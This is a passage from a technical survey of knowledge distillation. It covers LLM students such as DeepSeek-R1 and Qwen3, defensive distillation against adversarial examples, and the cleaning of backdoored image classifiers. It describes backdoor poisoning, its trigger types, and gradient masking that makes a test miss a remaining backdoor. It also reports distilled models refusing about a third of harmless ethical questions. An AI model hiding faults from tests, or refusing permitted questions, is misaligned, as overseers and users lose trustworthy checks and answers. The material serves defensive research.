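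The choice of D also matters, but only if the student can't match the teacher, as is normal for a small student. The KL divergence defined so far, Σ p_T ln(p_T / p_S), is called the forward KL and weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL, Σ p_S ln(p_S / p_T), weights each token by the student's probability instead.

Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one. One student gives the good ones 0.3 each and the bad one 0.4. Another gives 0.96 to one good continuation and 0.02 to each of the others. The forward KL is 0.42 for the first student and 1.24 for the second, while the reverse KL is 0.90 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Training on the forward KL therefore favours a student that covers everything the teacher might write, even if it often writes something bad, while training on the reverse KL favours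 one that writes less varied but safer text. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the forward KL can lead a small student to hallucinate, but they found that the best choice depended on the task.

Reverse KL is also practical for on-policy distillation. It is the average of ln(p_S / p_T) over tokens that the student produces, so the developer can estimate it from the teacher's probability for each of those tokens, without the teacher's probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. However, Song and Zheng point out that this signal can make a bad token less likely but doesn't indicate which token the teacher would have chosen.

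Student-written text takes less compute to generate than teacher-written text because the student is smaller. But the text goes out of date as the student changes, so the developer needs the teacher throughout training and can't simply reuse the teacher's scores for the next student. Those scores may also be unreliable. Song and Zheng note that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's error.

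On-policy distillation has become common since 2025, often as the second half of a longer procedure. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) follows a typical procedure to train a 4-billion-parameter student from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The student first trains on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, with the forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy. It then writes four responses to each of 50,000 prompts and trains on them with the reverse KL. The hardware is within reach of a university group. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student needed one machine with eight H100 graphics processors, and larger students, including the E4B model from Google's Gemma 4 family, needed four such machines. Longer responses take more compute, and *Does On-Policy Distillation Need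 to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) examines, with teachers of up to 235 billion parameters, whether the student has to finish each response.

### DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma

The best-known use of sequence distillation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the teacher, R1, to reason. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and the required format. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning.

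DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples from R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these were reasoning problems and 200,000 covered other work such as writing and role-play. The students received only text, with no probabilities from R1.

DeepSeek also tried training a small model, with 32 billion parameters, directly by reinforcement learning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled models outperformed DeepSeek's attempts to train small models directly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of the distilled models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and programming. The comparison with direct training is DeepSeek's own, and it does not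 count the cost of training R1. But R1 had already been trained, and a small model that learns by trial and error starts with much weaker reasoning to learn from than one trained on R1's.

Alibaba distilled the six smaller models in its Qwen3 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists five with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In the first phase, the students trained on the teachers' responses, some with written-out reasoning and some without, to learn both styles. In the second phase, called on-policy distillation, the students wrote their own responses in both styles and learned to match a teacher's logits on those responses by minimising the KL divergence. This order makes sense because on-policy distillation needs a student that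 can already write.

Most of the savings come when people use the models. Going by the number of parameters active for each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about a seventh as much computation as the 235-billion-parameter teacher, and the smallest student needs about a fiftieth as much as Qwen3-32B.

Google's Gemma models use distillation earlier, during pretraining, the long initial training on general text. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, lists Gemma among several model families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining. It also cites a 2024 report of the opposite result. Busbridge and colleagues set out to determine when to expect each result.

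### When distillation beats ordinary training

They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy on new text, L_S, from its number of parameters N_S, the number of tokens D_S in its distillation data, and the teacher's own cross-entropy L_T:

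L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L̃_S is the cross-entropy the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The formula was accurate to about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The teacher's size and training data matter only through L_T, so they don't appear separately. A better teacher lowers the first term of the sum, but it also raises g, which represents how hard the teacher is for the student to imitate. Beyond a certain point the increase in g is larger, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew each time the teacher improved.

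Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on what the developer has to pay for. The total computation is approximately

C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T

where N_T is the teacher's number of parameters, D_T the number of tokens it trained on, and F(N) the cost of running a model with N parameters on one token. The terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher on the student's data, and of training the teacher. If a teacher ten times the student's size already exists, the last term disappears, but each token still costs about 13 units instead of 3. The same budget would pay for ordinary training on more than four times as much text.

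*Distillation Scaling Laws* concludes that distillation makes better use of computation than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching several students. Even then, ordinary training does at least as well once there is enough data or computation, and larger students need more of either to reach that point. If there is no teacher and only one small model is needed, ordinary training is always better.

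DeepSeek and Alibaba meet the first condition, since they had built their teachers as products. But the formula doesn't directly apply to their students, because it describes pretraining on a fixed collection of text. In on-policy distillation, as Song and Zheng note, the data change as the student learns. The formula also estimates how well a student predicts text, not how well it reasons or how closely it resembles its teacher.

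### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A student can be accurate and still disagree with its teacher on many inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Samuel Stanton and colleagues call this agreement fidelity and measure it separately from accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the closest student they could produce agreed with the teacher on 86% of test images. Even that figure overstates how much the student copied, because students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as much, since both were usually right.

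Lack of capacity can't explain the gap. In a simpler experiment, the teacher and student had the same architecture, so there were weights that would have made the student a perfect copy, but training did not reach them. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and after 5,000 passes it agreed on 83%. Stanton and colleagues also saw low fidelity when the networks classified film reviews.

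They did find a way to get a nearly perfect copy, which was to start the student close enough to the teacher. They set its starting weights to

θ_S = λ θ_T + (1 − λ) θ_R

where θ_T are the teacher's trained weights, θ_R are random ones and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student ended up as a mediocre copy. At 0.375 it suddenly reached almost full agreement. Using the random weights from which the teacher itself had started made no difference to agreement on test images (77.1%, against 77.2% with unrelated random weights).

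This threshold comes from one small image classifier, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other models. But it is a reason to worry about cleaning methods that start the student from a lightly damaged copy of the teacher. Training may return such a student to the function that the developer wanted to change, while students that start further from the teacher tend to learn a different one.

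A less faithful student is sometimes the more accurate one. However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small data sets, students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more from distillation, though agreement was never complete. Neither study measured which of the teacher's behaviours the students failed to copy.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

Some of these unmeasured differences show up in a study of models trained to reason. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled models, among them a DeepSeek-R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters, with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests. Their averages, in per cent, include the following:

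| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity score, instructions forbidding toxic text | 13.46 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers, general instructions to be biased | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Personal data leaked on direct request | 86.30 | 81.47 |
| Personal data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.53 | 49.70 |
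| Personal data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Refusals of harmless ethical questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |

Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping at least doubled, and leaks of personal data became less frequent. The leak test puts the data in the prompt and measures whether the model repeats them, so part of the improvement may be a greater tendency to refuse. The same models refused nearly a third of harmless ethical questions. But they became less cautious in other ways. On questions about events after their training data ended, where they should admit ignorance, refusals fell from 24.52% to 8.15%. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the distilled models had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for the instruction-tuned ones.

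Kini and colleagues suggest that a student can take over or amplify its teacher's biases, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* likewise warns that a student will inherit bias even when the data is unbiased. These figures can't confirm that, because Kini and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, not the teacher, R1. The stereotyping might have come from the teacher, or the student might have lost some of the restraint that instruction tuning provides. The student's weights also may not have come from the baseline model, in which case the student may never have had that restraint.

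They propose using the KL divergence to measure how far a model's outputs have drifted from the baseline, as a warning sign. The evidence is mixed. On neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had drifted slightly further than one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but the average toxicity score was lower for distilled models (20.28%) than for those trained by reinforcement learning (31.37%). Total drift evidently doesn't show which behaviour has changed. Developers' own reports also help little. Kini and colleagues examined six areas and found that the reports on DeepSeek's distilled models cover only safety, while the Qwen3 report covers none.

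For a developer who wants a cheaper version of the same model, any such difference from the teacher is unwelcome, even if it happens to be an improvement. Cleaning tries to use this imperfect copying to remove unwanted behaviour. But in Kini and colleagues' results, fewer privacy leaks came with more stereotyping, and neither change was intended, so a cleaning method has to control which of the teacher's behaviours the student fails to copy.

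## Defensive distillation against adversarial inputs

In the same year as Hinton's paper, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tried to use distillation to correct a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, 2015). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the network's training, because ordinary training leaves networks with this weakness.

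Papernot and colleagues called their method defensive distillation. Teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student takes just as much computation to run. The developer first trains the teacher on labelled images with the softmax at a high temperature T. The teacher then labels the same images with the probabilities it outputs at T. The student starts without any of the teacher's weights and trains on these soft targets at the same temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

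Papernot and colleagues expected soft targets to produce a smoother function, one whose output changes less when the input changes slightly, because soft targets don't push a network towards complete confidence in one class. But they also noted that a perfectly trained student would compute the same function as its teacher, and so would have all the teacher's adversarial examples. They hoped distillation would still help because real training doesn't produce a perfect copy.

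### Why the student's gradients vanish

Many methods of finding adversarial examples use gradients, in this case the rate at which each class's probability changes as a pixel changes. With x_j for the value of pixel j, differentiating the softmax gives

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) p_i Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues pointed to the factor 1/T, which makes the gradients smaller at high temperatures if the logits stay the same. However, the student runs at T = 1, where this factor has no effect. The researchers suggested that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity from training, but said this needed further analysis.

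Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a different explanation. During training, the softmax divides the student's logits by T, so the student learns to produce logits about T times as large as usual. At test time T is set to 1, so the softmax receives these large logits undivided. In their MNIST experiment, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a student distilled at T = 100.

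Suppose that, at T = 100, a student gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. Its logits could be 400, 200 and −100. At T = 1, the probability of dog falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and that of truck to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Every term in the formula that isn't already zero contains at least one of these tiny probabilities, so all the gradients become too small for the usual 32-bit number format, which rounds them to zero.

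The temperature doesn't affect the order of the classes, so the student classifies every image the same way at T = 1 as at T = 100. Any adversarial example that fools it at one temperature therefore also fools it at the other. Running the student at T = 1 only removes the gradients that would help an attacker find such an example.

### The reported protection

Papernot and colleagues tested networks with nine layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network they took 100 test images and tried to alter each one so that the network would assign it to each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which makes 900 attempts. Their attack used gradients to choose a few input values and changed those by a large amount. It could change up to 112 values, which is a seventh of the pixels in an MNIST image. They tried nine temperatures from 1 to 100, including these:

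| Distillation temperature | Successful attempts, MNIST | Successful attempts, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. It never fell by more than 1.28 points on MNIST or 1.37 on CIFAR-10 at any temperature tested. The attack also had to change more of the image to succeed. The average share of input values it had to alter, which is the paper's measure of robustness, rose from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST and from 0.39% to about 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

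With hindsight, some of the paper's other results suggest that the protection came from the enlarged logits. The student distilled at T = 1 also learned from soft targets, yet the attack worked on it about as well as on an ordinary network. When Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network without a teacher, on labels softened by a fixed amount, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection came from the teacher's information about how classes are related. But neither network changed temperature between training and use, which explains the results at least as well.

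Papernot and colleagues measured the gradients of their CIFAR-10 networks on 10,000 test images. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 8 images for an ordinary network and on 7,908 for a student distilled at T = 100. They took this as evidence of a smoother function, but they were computing in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot store numbers that small at full precision. Their figures also imply that the student distilled at T = 20 had an average confidence of about 99.6% on the images it classified correctly. Outputs that are nearly always close to 0 or 1 give a gradient-based search very little information.

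The paper acknowledges that other attacks might still work. It also argues that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model and it wasn't clear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could adapt. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes every pixel by a small amount. That attack also depends on gradients, so the result could not independently confirm that the defence worked.

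### Carlini and Wagner's tests

In their short reply, Carlini and Wagner corrected for the size of the logits and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on an MNIST student distilled at T = 100, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, and in 86% of attempts on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that distillation made the network easier to fool.

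Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), provides a fairer comparison. It introduces three stronger attacks, each of which tries to keep a different measure of change as small as possible. All three found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on distilled and ordinary networks alike. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, the average changes were:

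| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance from the original | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures rose by about 80%, though from a very low level. A change of 0.023 is about six steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the protection would be of little practical use.

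They also repeated the experiment on temperature. As before, the older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose. With one of the new attacks, the temperature made no difference to how much an image had to change (the correlation was −0.05). The fast gradient sign method still failed after a correction for the enlarged logits, and this remained unexplained. Rounding therefore can't be the whole reason the older attacks failed.

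Other evidence came from tests that don't need the distilled network's gradients. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained for the same task. Papernot, McDaniel and their co-authors used this property against their own defence in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained an undistilled substitute to imitate a distilled network and made adversarial examples for the substitute. These examples fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures they tested (5, 10 and 100), although the same attack had failed when they applied it to the distilled network directly. Carlini and Wagner also found that examples made for an ordinary network fooled a distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them with enough confidence. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reported that distilled networks were also vulnerable to an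 attack that uses only the network's final decisions.

This also explains why starting the student from fresh weights did not remove the weakness. Networks that learn the same task tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples, even if they trained on different data, so a student that learns the task in much the same way as its teacher is likely to acquire the weakness too. A backdoor is different because a network doesn't normally have one unless someone has put it there.

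### Hiding a fault from a test

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The original test of defensive distillation measured how often one search method found adversarial examples, but distillation had disabled that method. The low success rate, though correct, couldn't show whether the adversarial examples were gone.

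The same problem can affect tests of any cleaned model. If the cleaning disables the test, a good result is no evidence that the fault is gone. For example, a developer might search a classifier for backdoor triggers by following the gradients of its output probabilities. If the cleaning had also made the logits a hundred times larger, the search could find nothing even if the backdoor remained.

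Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails before relying on the defence, and then testing attacks designed for that particular defence. They also recommend checking whether adversarial examples made for an unprotected model fool the protected one, which is useful because the defence has no effect on the model used to make them. One successful attack proves that the protected model is still vulnerable, but it may be vulnerable even if every attack fails.

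The mistake turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all said to withstand attackers with full access to the model, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Gradient masking can also occur without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballot papers, some normally trained networks were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, which made them look more robust than they were.

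### What remains of the defence

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledge that attackers can evade their original method, and propose a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with random units switched off, and the variation in its logits measures how uncertain it is. The image's new label gives an extra "outlier" class a probability proportional to that uncertainty, and gives the rest to the correct class. All other classes get zero. The second network therefore learns nothing from its labels about which classes resemble each other, although the 2015 paper attributed much of the protection to this information.

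The new version classified 97.28% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It was about as resistant to adversarial examples made for other networks as to direct attacks, which suggests that it wasn't merely masking gradients. But its protection weakened as the changes to the images grew, and one attack still succeeded within a certain range of settings. Papernot and McDaniel tested it only on MNIST and described the evaluation as preliminary. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, describes defensive distillation as no longer reliable on its own, though it credits the method with drawing attention to smooth decision boundaries.

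Researchers still use soft targets against adversarial examples, in combination with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly makes adversarial examples for the network as it learns, and trains it to classify them correctly. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call this the most effective defence in practice. Adversarial distillation replaces the correct labels with the soft targets of a teacher that is already robust. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Goldblum and colleagues were the first to try it. In the version that Lee and Chung analyse, the loss for one image is

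L = H( p_T(x), p_S(x + δ) )

where H is the cross-entropy, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, x is the original image and δ is a small change chosen to fool the current student. The student thus has to give the altered image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Defensive distillation never trained on altered images, which made it simpler to use but meant that nothing in its loss directly rewarded resistance to them.

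However, robustness doesn't pass reliably from teacher to student. Lee and Chung report that a more robust teacher often fails to help and can make the student worse. For each of several network designs, they trained ten networks with each of two kinds of adversarial training, and ten with distillation from each of four teachers. They found 8,979 training images that all 60 networks of a small design misclassified, and 1,559 for a much larger design. A large teacher can be confident about images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung argue that the student then memorises accidental patterns in those images, which makes it easier to fool on new ones. They recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student cannot learn.

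*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that students learn more robustness from a teacher when adversarial examples made to fool the student also fool the teacher, and its method gives those examples more weight in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, instead add slightly altered images on which the teacher does at least as well as on the originals. They report more robust students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including against adversarial examples made using other networks, a kind of test that had revealed the weakness of defensive distillation.

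## Cleaning backdoored image classifiers

Distillation is more likely to work against backdoors than against adversarial examples, because a student can learn to classify images well without learning the backdoor. *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that recognises a stop sign but classifies it as a speed limit of 50 when the sign has a small patch on it. The buyer may receive some clean images to test the network, but the network classifies those correctly.

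In the usual attack, the attacker adds the trigger to part of the training data (10% in most of Pang and colleagues' experiments) and relabels those images as the target class. The network then minimises

L = E_clean[ H(y, p(x)) ] + E_poisoned[ H(t, p(Φ(x))) ]

where H is the cross-entropy, p(x) the network's probabilities for image x, y the correct label, t the target class and Φ the operation that adds the trigger. Unlike BadNets, with its small patch, some attacks alter the whole image slightly. Blend mixes in random noise, SIG adds sinusoidal stripes and WaNet warps the image. Clean-label attacks leave the labels alone and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

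### Measuring a cleaned network

The two measures are accuracy on clean test images and the attack success rate, which Yan and colleagues define as

ASR = P( S(Φ(x)) = t | y ≠ t, S(x) = y )

where S(x) is the class that network S chooses for image x. The first condition excludes images that really belong to the target class, which would count as successes without any backdoor. The second excludes images that the network misclassifies even without the trigger. Li and colleagues simply count the share of triggered images that the network misclassifies as the target class, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

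Researchers can measure this rate because they implanted the backdoor themselves. A developer with a suspect network usually doesn't know the trigger and sees only how much the cleaning lowers accuracy. Yan and colleagues point out that this developer can't tell how aggressive the cleaning has to be.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network and use it as the teacher. The student is the original network, which starts with its weights unchanged. For CIFAR-10, they trained both networks on the same 2,500 clean, labelled images (5% of the training set), with ten passes for the student. Both networks use WRN-16-1, a small architecture with 16 layers, most of them arranged in three groups.

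At the end of each group, the activations F consist of many channels, each of which is a grid of numbers covering the image. The attention map adds up their squares at each position:

A(F) = Σ_c F_c²

The student's loss for one image is

L = H(y, p_S(x)) + β Σ_l ‖ A(F_T^l)/‖A(F_T^l)‖ − A(F_S^l)/‖A(F_S^l)‖ ‖

where l runs over the three groups, F_T^l and F_S^l are the teacher's and student's activations, and β sets the weight of the attention term. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern has to match. On an image with a trigger, the attention of a backdoored network is concentrated on the trigger. Training uses no such images, but the tests do, with these results in per cent:

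| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after attention distillation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 4.77 | 85.65 | 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 19.63 | 81.24 | 79.16 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 4.04 | 84.95 | 81.68 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 9.18 | 82.43 | 80.34 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 2.52 | 84.36 | 81.95 |
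| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 3.18 | 82.38 | 80.73 |

The Trojan attack takes over existing neurons, and Refool's trigger looks like a natural reflection. The Refool results are for GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images, and the other results are for CIFAR-10.

The method needs a fair amount of clean data. With 1% of the training set, the average attack success rate was still 35.93%, and with 20% it was close to zero. A larger β removes more of the backdoor, but a value of 50,000 reduced the network's accuracy by more than half.

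Li and colleagues suggest that the student ends up cleaner than its teacher because it benefits both from the teacher's fine-tuning, which has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and from its own training on clean images. They also argue that a map summed over channels trains even neurons that clean images don't activate. This can be true only of neurons that are at least weakly active, since the derivative of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero.

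Li and colleagues also trained teachers from scratch on the 2,500 clean images, so these teachers had never had a backdoor. Against BadNets, they brought the attack success rate down to between 2.95% and 4.68%, hardly better than the 4.77% with a fine-tuned teacher. What remained of the backdoor in the fine-tuned teacher evidently did little harm over such a short training run. The new teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, and their students reached 75% to 79%. These accuracies are low because 2,500 images are too few to train a good classifier, which is why someone would clean a network instead of training a new one.

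Longer training can undo some of the benefit. In a test run of 20 passes, the student overfitted to its partly cleaned teacher. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves. A developer can check this without knowing the trigger.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Yan and colleagues object that the original networks were weak, at about 84% accuracy. Their own backdoored networks averaged 94.95%, and attention distillation reduced this to 90.62%. On CIFAR-100 it left attack success rates above 80%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that attention distillation left a non-negligible part of the backdoor, and reported better results from matching the relations between attention maps of different layers.

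### Distilling the suspect network on unlabelled images

In Pang and colleagues' method, the teacher is the suspect network, a ResNet-18, and the student is a copy with about a fifth of its weights replaced by random values. The proportion replaced rises from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last large ones, because early layers detect simple features that are hard to relearn. The student then trains on 2,500 unlabelled clean images to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities.

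Pang and colleagues tested six attacks, with 14 backdoored networks for each. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On GTSRB, the success rate fell from 97.48% to 0.54%, and accuracy fell from 97.91% to 97.05%. Attention distillation, even though it had labels, left average success rates of 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and 31.83% on GTSRB. Its worst CIFAR-10 result was 52.74%, against a clean-label attack. Pang and colleagues suspect that this attack is hard to remove by fine-tuning, which attention distillation relies on.

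The student needs some random weights because an exact copy would agree with the teacher on every image, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. How the random weights were distributed across layers made little difference in most cases. Replacing the same proportion of weights in every layer gave an attack success rate of 3.87% and an accuracy of 91.39%, almost the same as the more elaborate scheme. Only concentrating the random weights in the early layers was clearly worse, with an accuracy of 86.30%.

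Stanton and colleagues' experiments suggested that a student starting this close to its teacher might become a full copy again. Here, the student recovered most of the teacher's accuracy but not most of the backdoors.

### Why clean images don't teach the backdoor

Pang and colleagues argue that a backdoored teacher's outputs on clean images show only its normal behaviour. If so, a student trained on those outputs has no examples of the backdoor to imitate, and nothing in its training teaches it to treat a trigger differently from any other small mark.

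Soft targets could still undermine this argument, because a teacher's probabilities for clean images might contain information about the trigger, much as the probabilities for other digits contained information about the omitted 3. Pang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's winning class alone, which would remove most of that information. For five of the six attacks, the attack success rate changed by about half a percentage point or less. For WaNet, it was 9.86% with soft targets and 3.16% with the winning class.

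WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, which ordinary images may resemble to some degree. With twice as many clean images, the attack success rate for WaNet rose to 16.67%, while the rate for BadNets stayed at 3.00%. Pang and colleagues also cleaned CIFAR-10 networks with unrelated images. When they used traffic signs, the WaNet backdoor still worked in 83.89% of cases, possibly because the signs' simple shapes set it off. When they used photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with many more classes, Blend still worked in 61.75%, perhaps because some of those photographs contain light noise like Blend's trigger. The images used for cleaning therefore must not resemble the trigger, which is hard to ensure when the trigger is unknown.

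*INK* (2023) also supports the argument in the case of ordinary backdoors. It tested four standard attacks with students that had the same architecture and data as the teacher, a different architecture, or different data. The backdoors mostly did not transfer to the students.

However, the argument applies only to what the student learns from the teacher. In attention distillation the student already has the backdoor, and if clean images don't activate it, training on them may do little to remove it. Ying and Wu therefore alter the clean images to bring out backdoor-like behaviour in the student. The student receives the altered image and learns to match the fine-tuned teacher, which receives the original. They report better results than attention distillation against six attacks.

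### Distillation without any data

The argument also predicts that a student will learn the backdoor if the transfer set covers the inputs that activate it. Yan and colleagues' data-free method, DHBE, provides a test. A generator network turns random numbers z into artificial images G(z). It trains to find images on which teacher T and student S disagree, while the student trains to reduce the disagreement between their logits:

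D = E_z ‖ T(G(z)) − S(G(z)) ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Whenever the student catches up on one kind of image, the generator moves on to another, so the student approaches the teacher over the whole input space. In Yan and colleagues' tests with many different patches, students trained by this kind of distillation alone had an average attack success rate of 50%, and for some triggers it was 98%. Distillation on images reconstructed from the teacher gave similar results.

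This fits the prediction. However, DHBE's student starts as an exact copy of the teacher to save time, and if the students in the comparison did too, they may have kept the backdoor instead of learning it. Even so, *Revisiting Data-free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* also treats artificial and unrelated transfer images as a security risk when the teacher is untrusted, and proposes a defence for this case.

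To remove the backdoor, DHBE trains a second generator, which produces small patches p that change the student's output as much as possible. The student has to learn to ignore them, through the penalty

R = E ‖ S(x) − S(x + p) ‖₁

The method relies on a trigger changing an image far less than a real change of class would. Yan and colleagues estimate the average total change in pixel values needed to turn one class into another. This is about 283 for cat and dog, the closest pair in CIFAR-10. A trigger of 5 by 5 pixels with three colour channels can change pixel values by at most 75 in total. A network that responds strongly to such a small change is therefore probably responding to a backdoor.

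They tested nine backdoored ResNet-18 networks, using three attacks with patches of three sizes. With the penalty, the average attack success rate fell from 87.31% to 1.59%, and accuracy from 94.95% to 94.27%. Cleaning one network took about six hours on a single graphics card.

DHBE still reduced the rate from 100% to 8.9% with the penalty's weight set to zero. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the patched images, which still pass through the student and affect the statistics it uses to normalise its activations. Their evidence that the penalty is needed comes from the comparison with distillation alone.

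The penalty covers only small patches, and all the attacks tested used patches, so the results don't show that the method would work against WaNet or SIG. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, removing a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels reduced accuracy from 68.51% to 64.29%. Yan and colleagues warn that faces differ less from one another than the classes in CIFAR-10 do, which makes it harder to tell a trigger from a real change of class. In one face-recognition test, the attack success rate after cleaning was 6.49%.

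### A weak response can still be a backdoor

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Yan and colleagues put the same trigger into an image several times to see whether a weak remaining response would add up. For a BadNets trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, the attack success rates after cleaning were:

| Method | One trigger | Four triggers | Nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.97% | 37.98% | 66.32% |
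| Attention distillation | 7.08% | 84.34% | 100% |
| DHBE | 0.12% | 0.22% | 1.00% |

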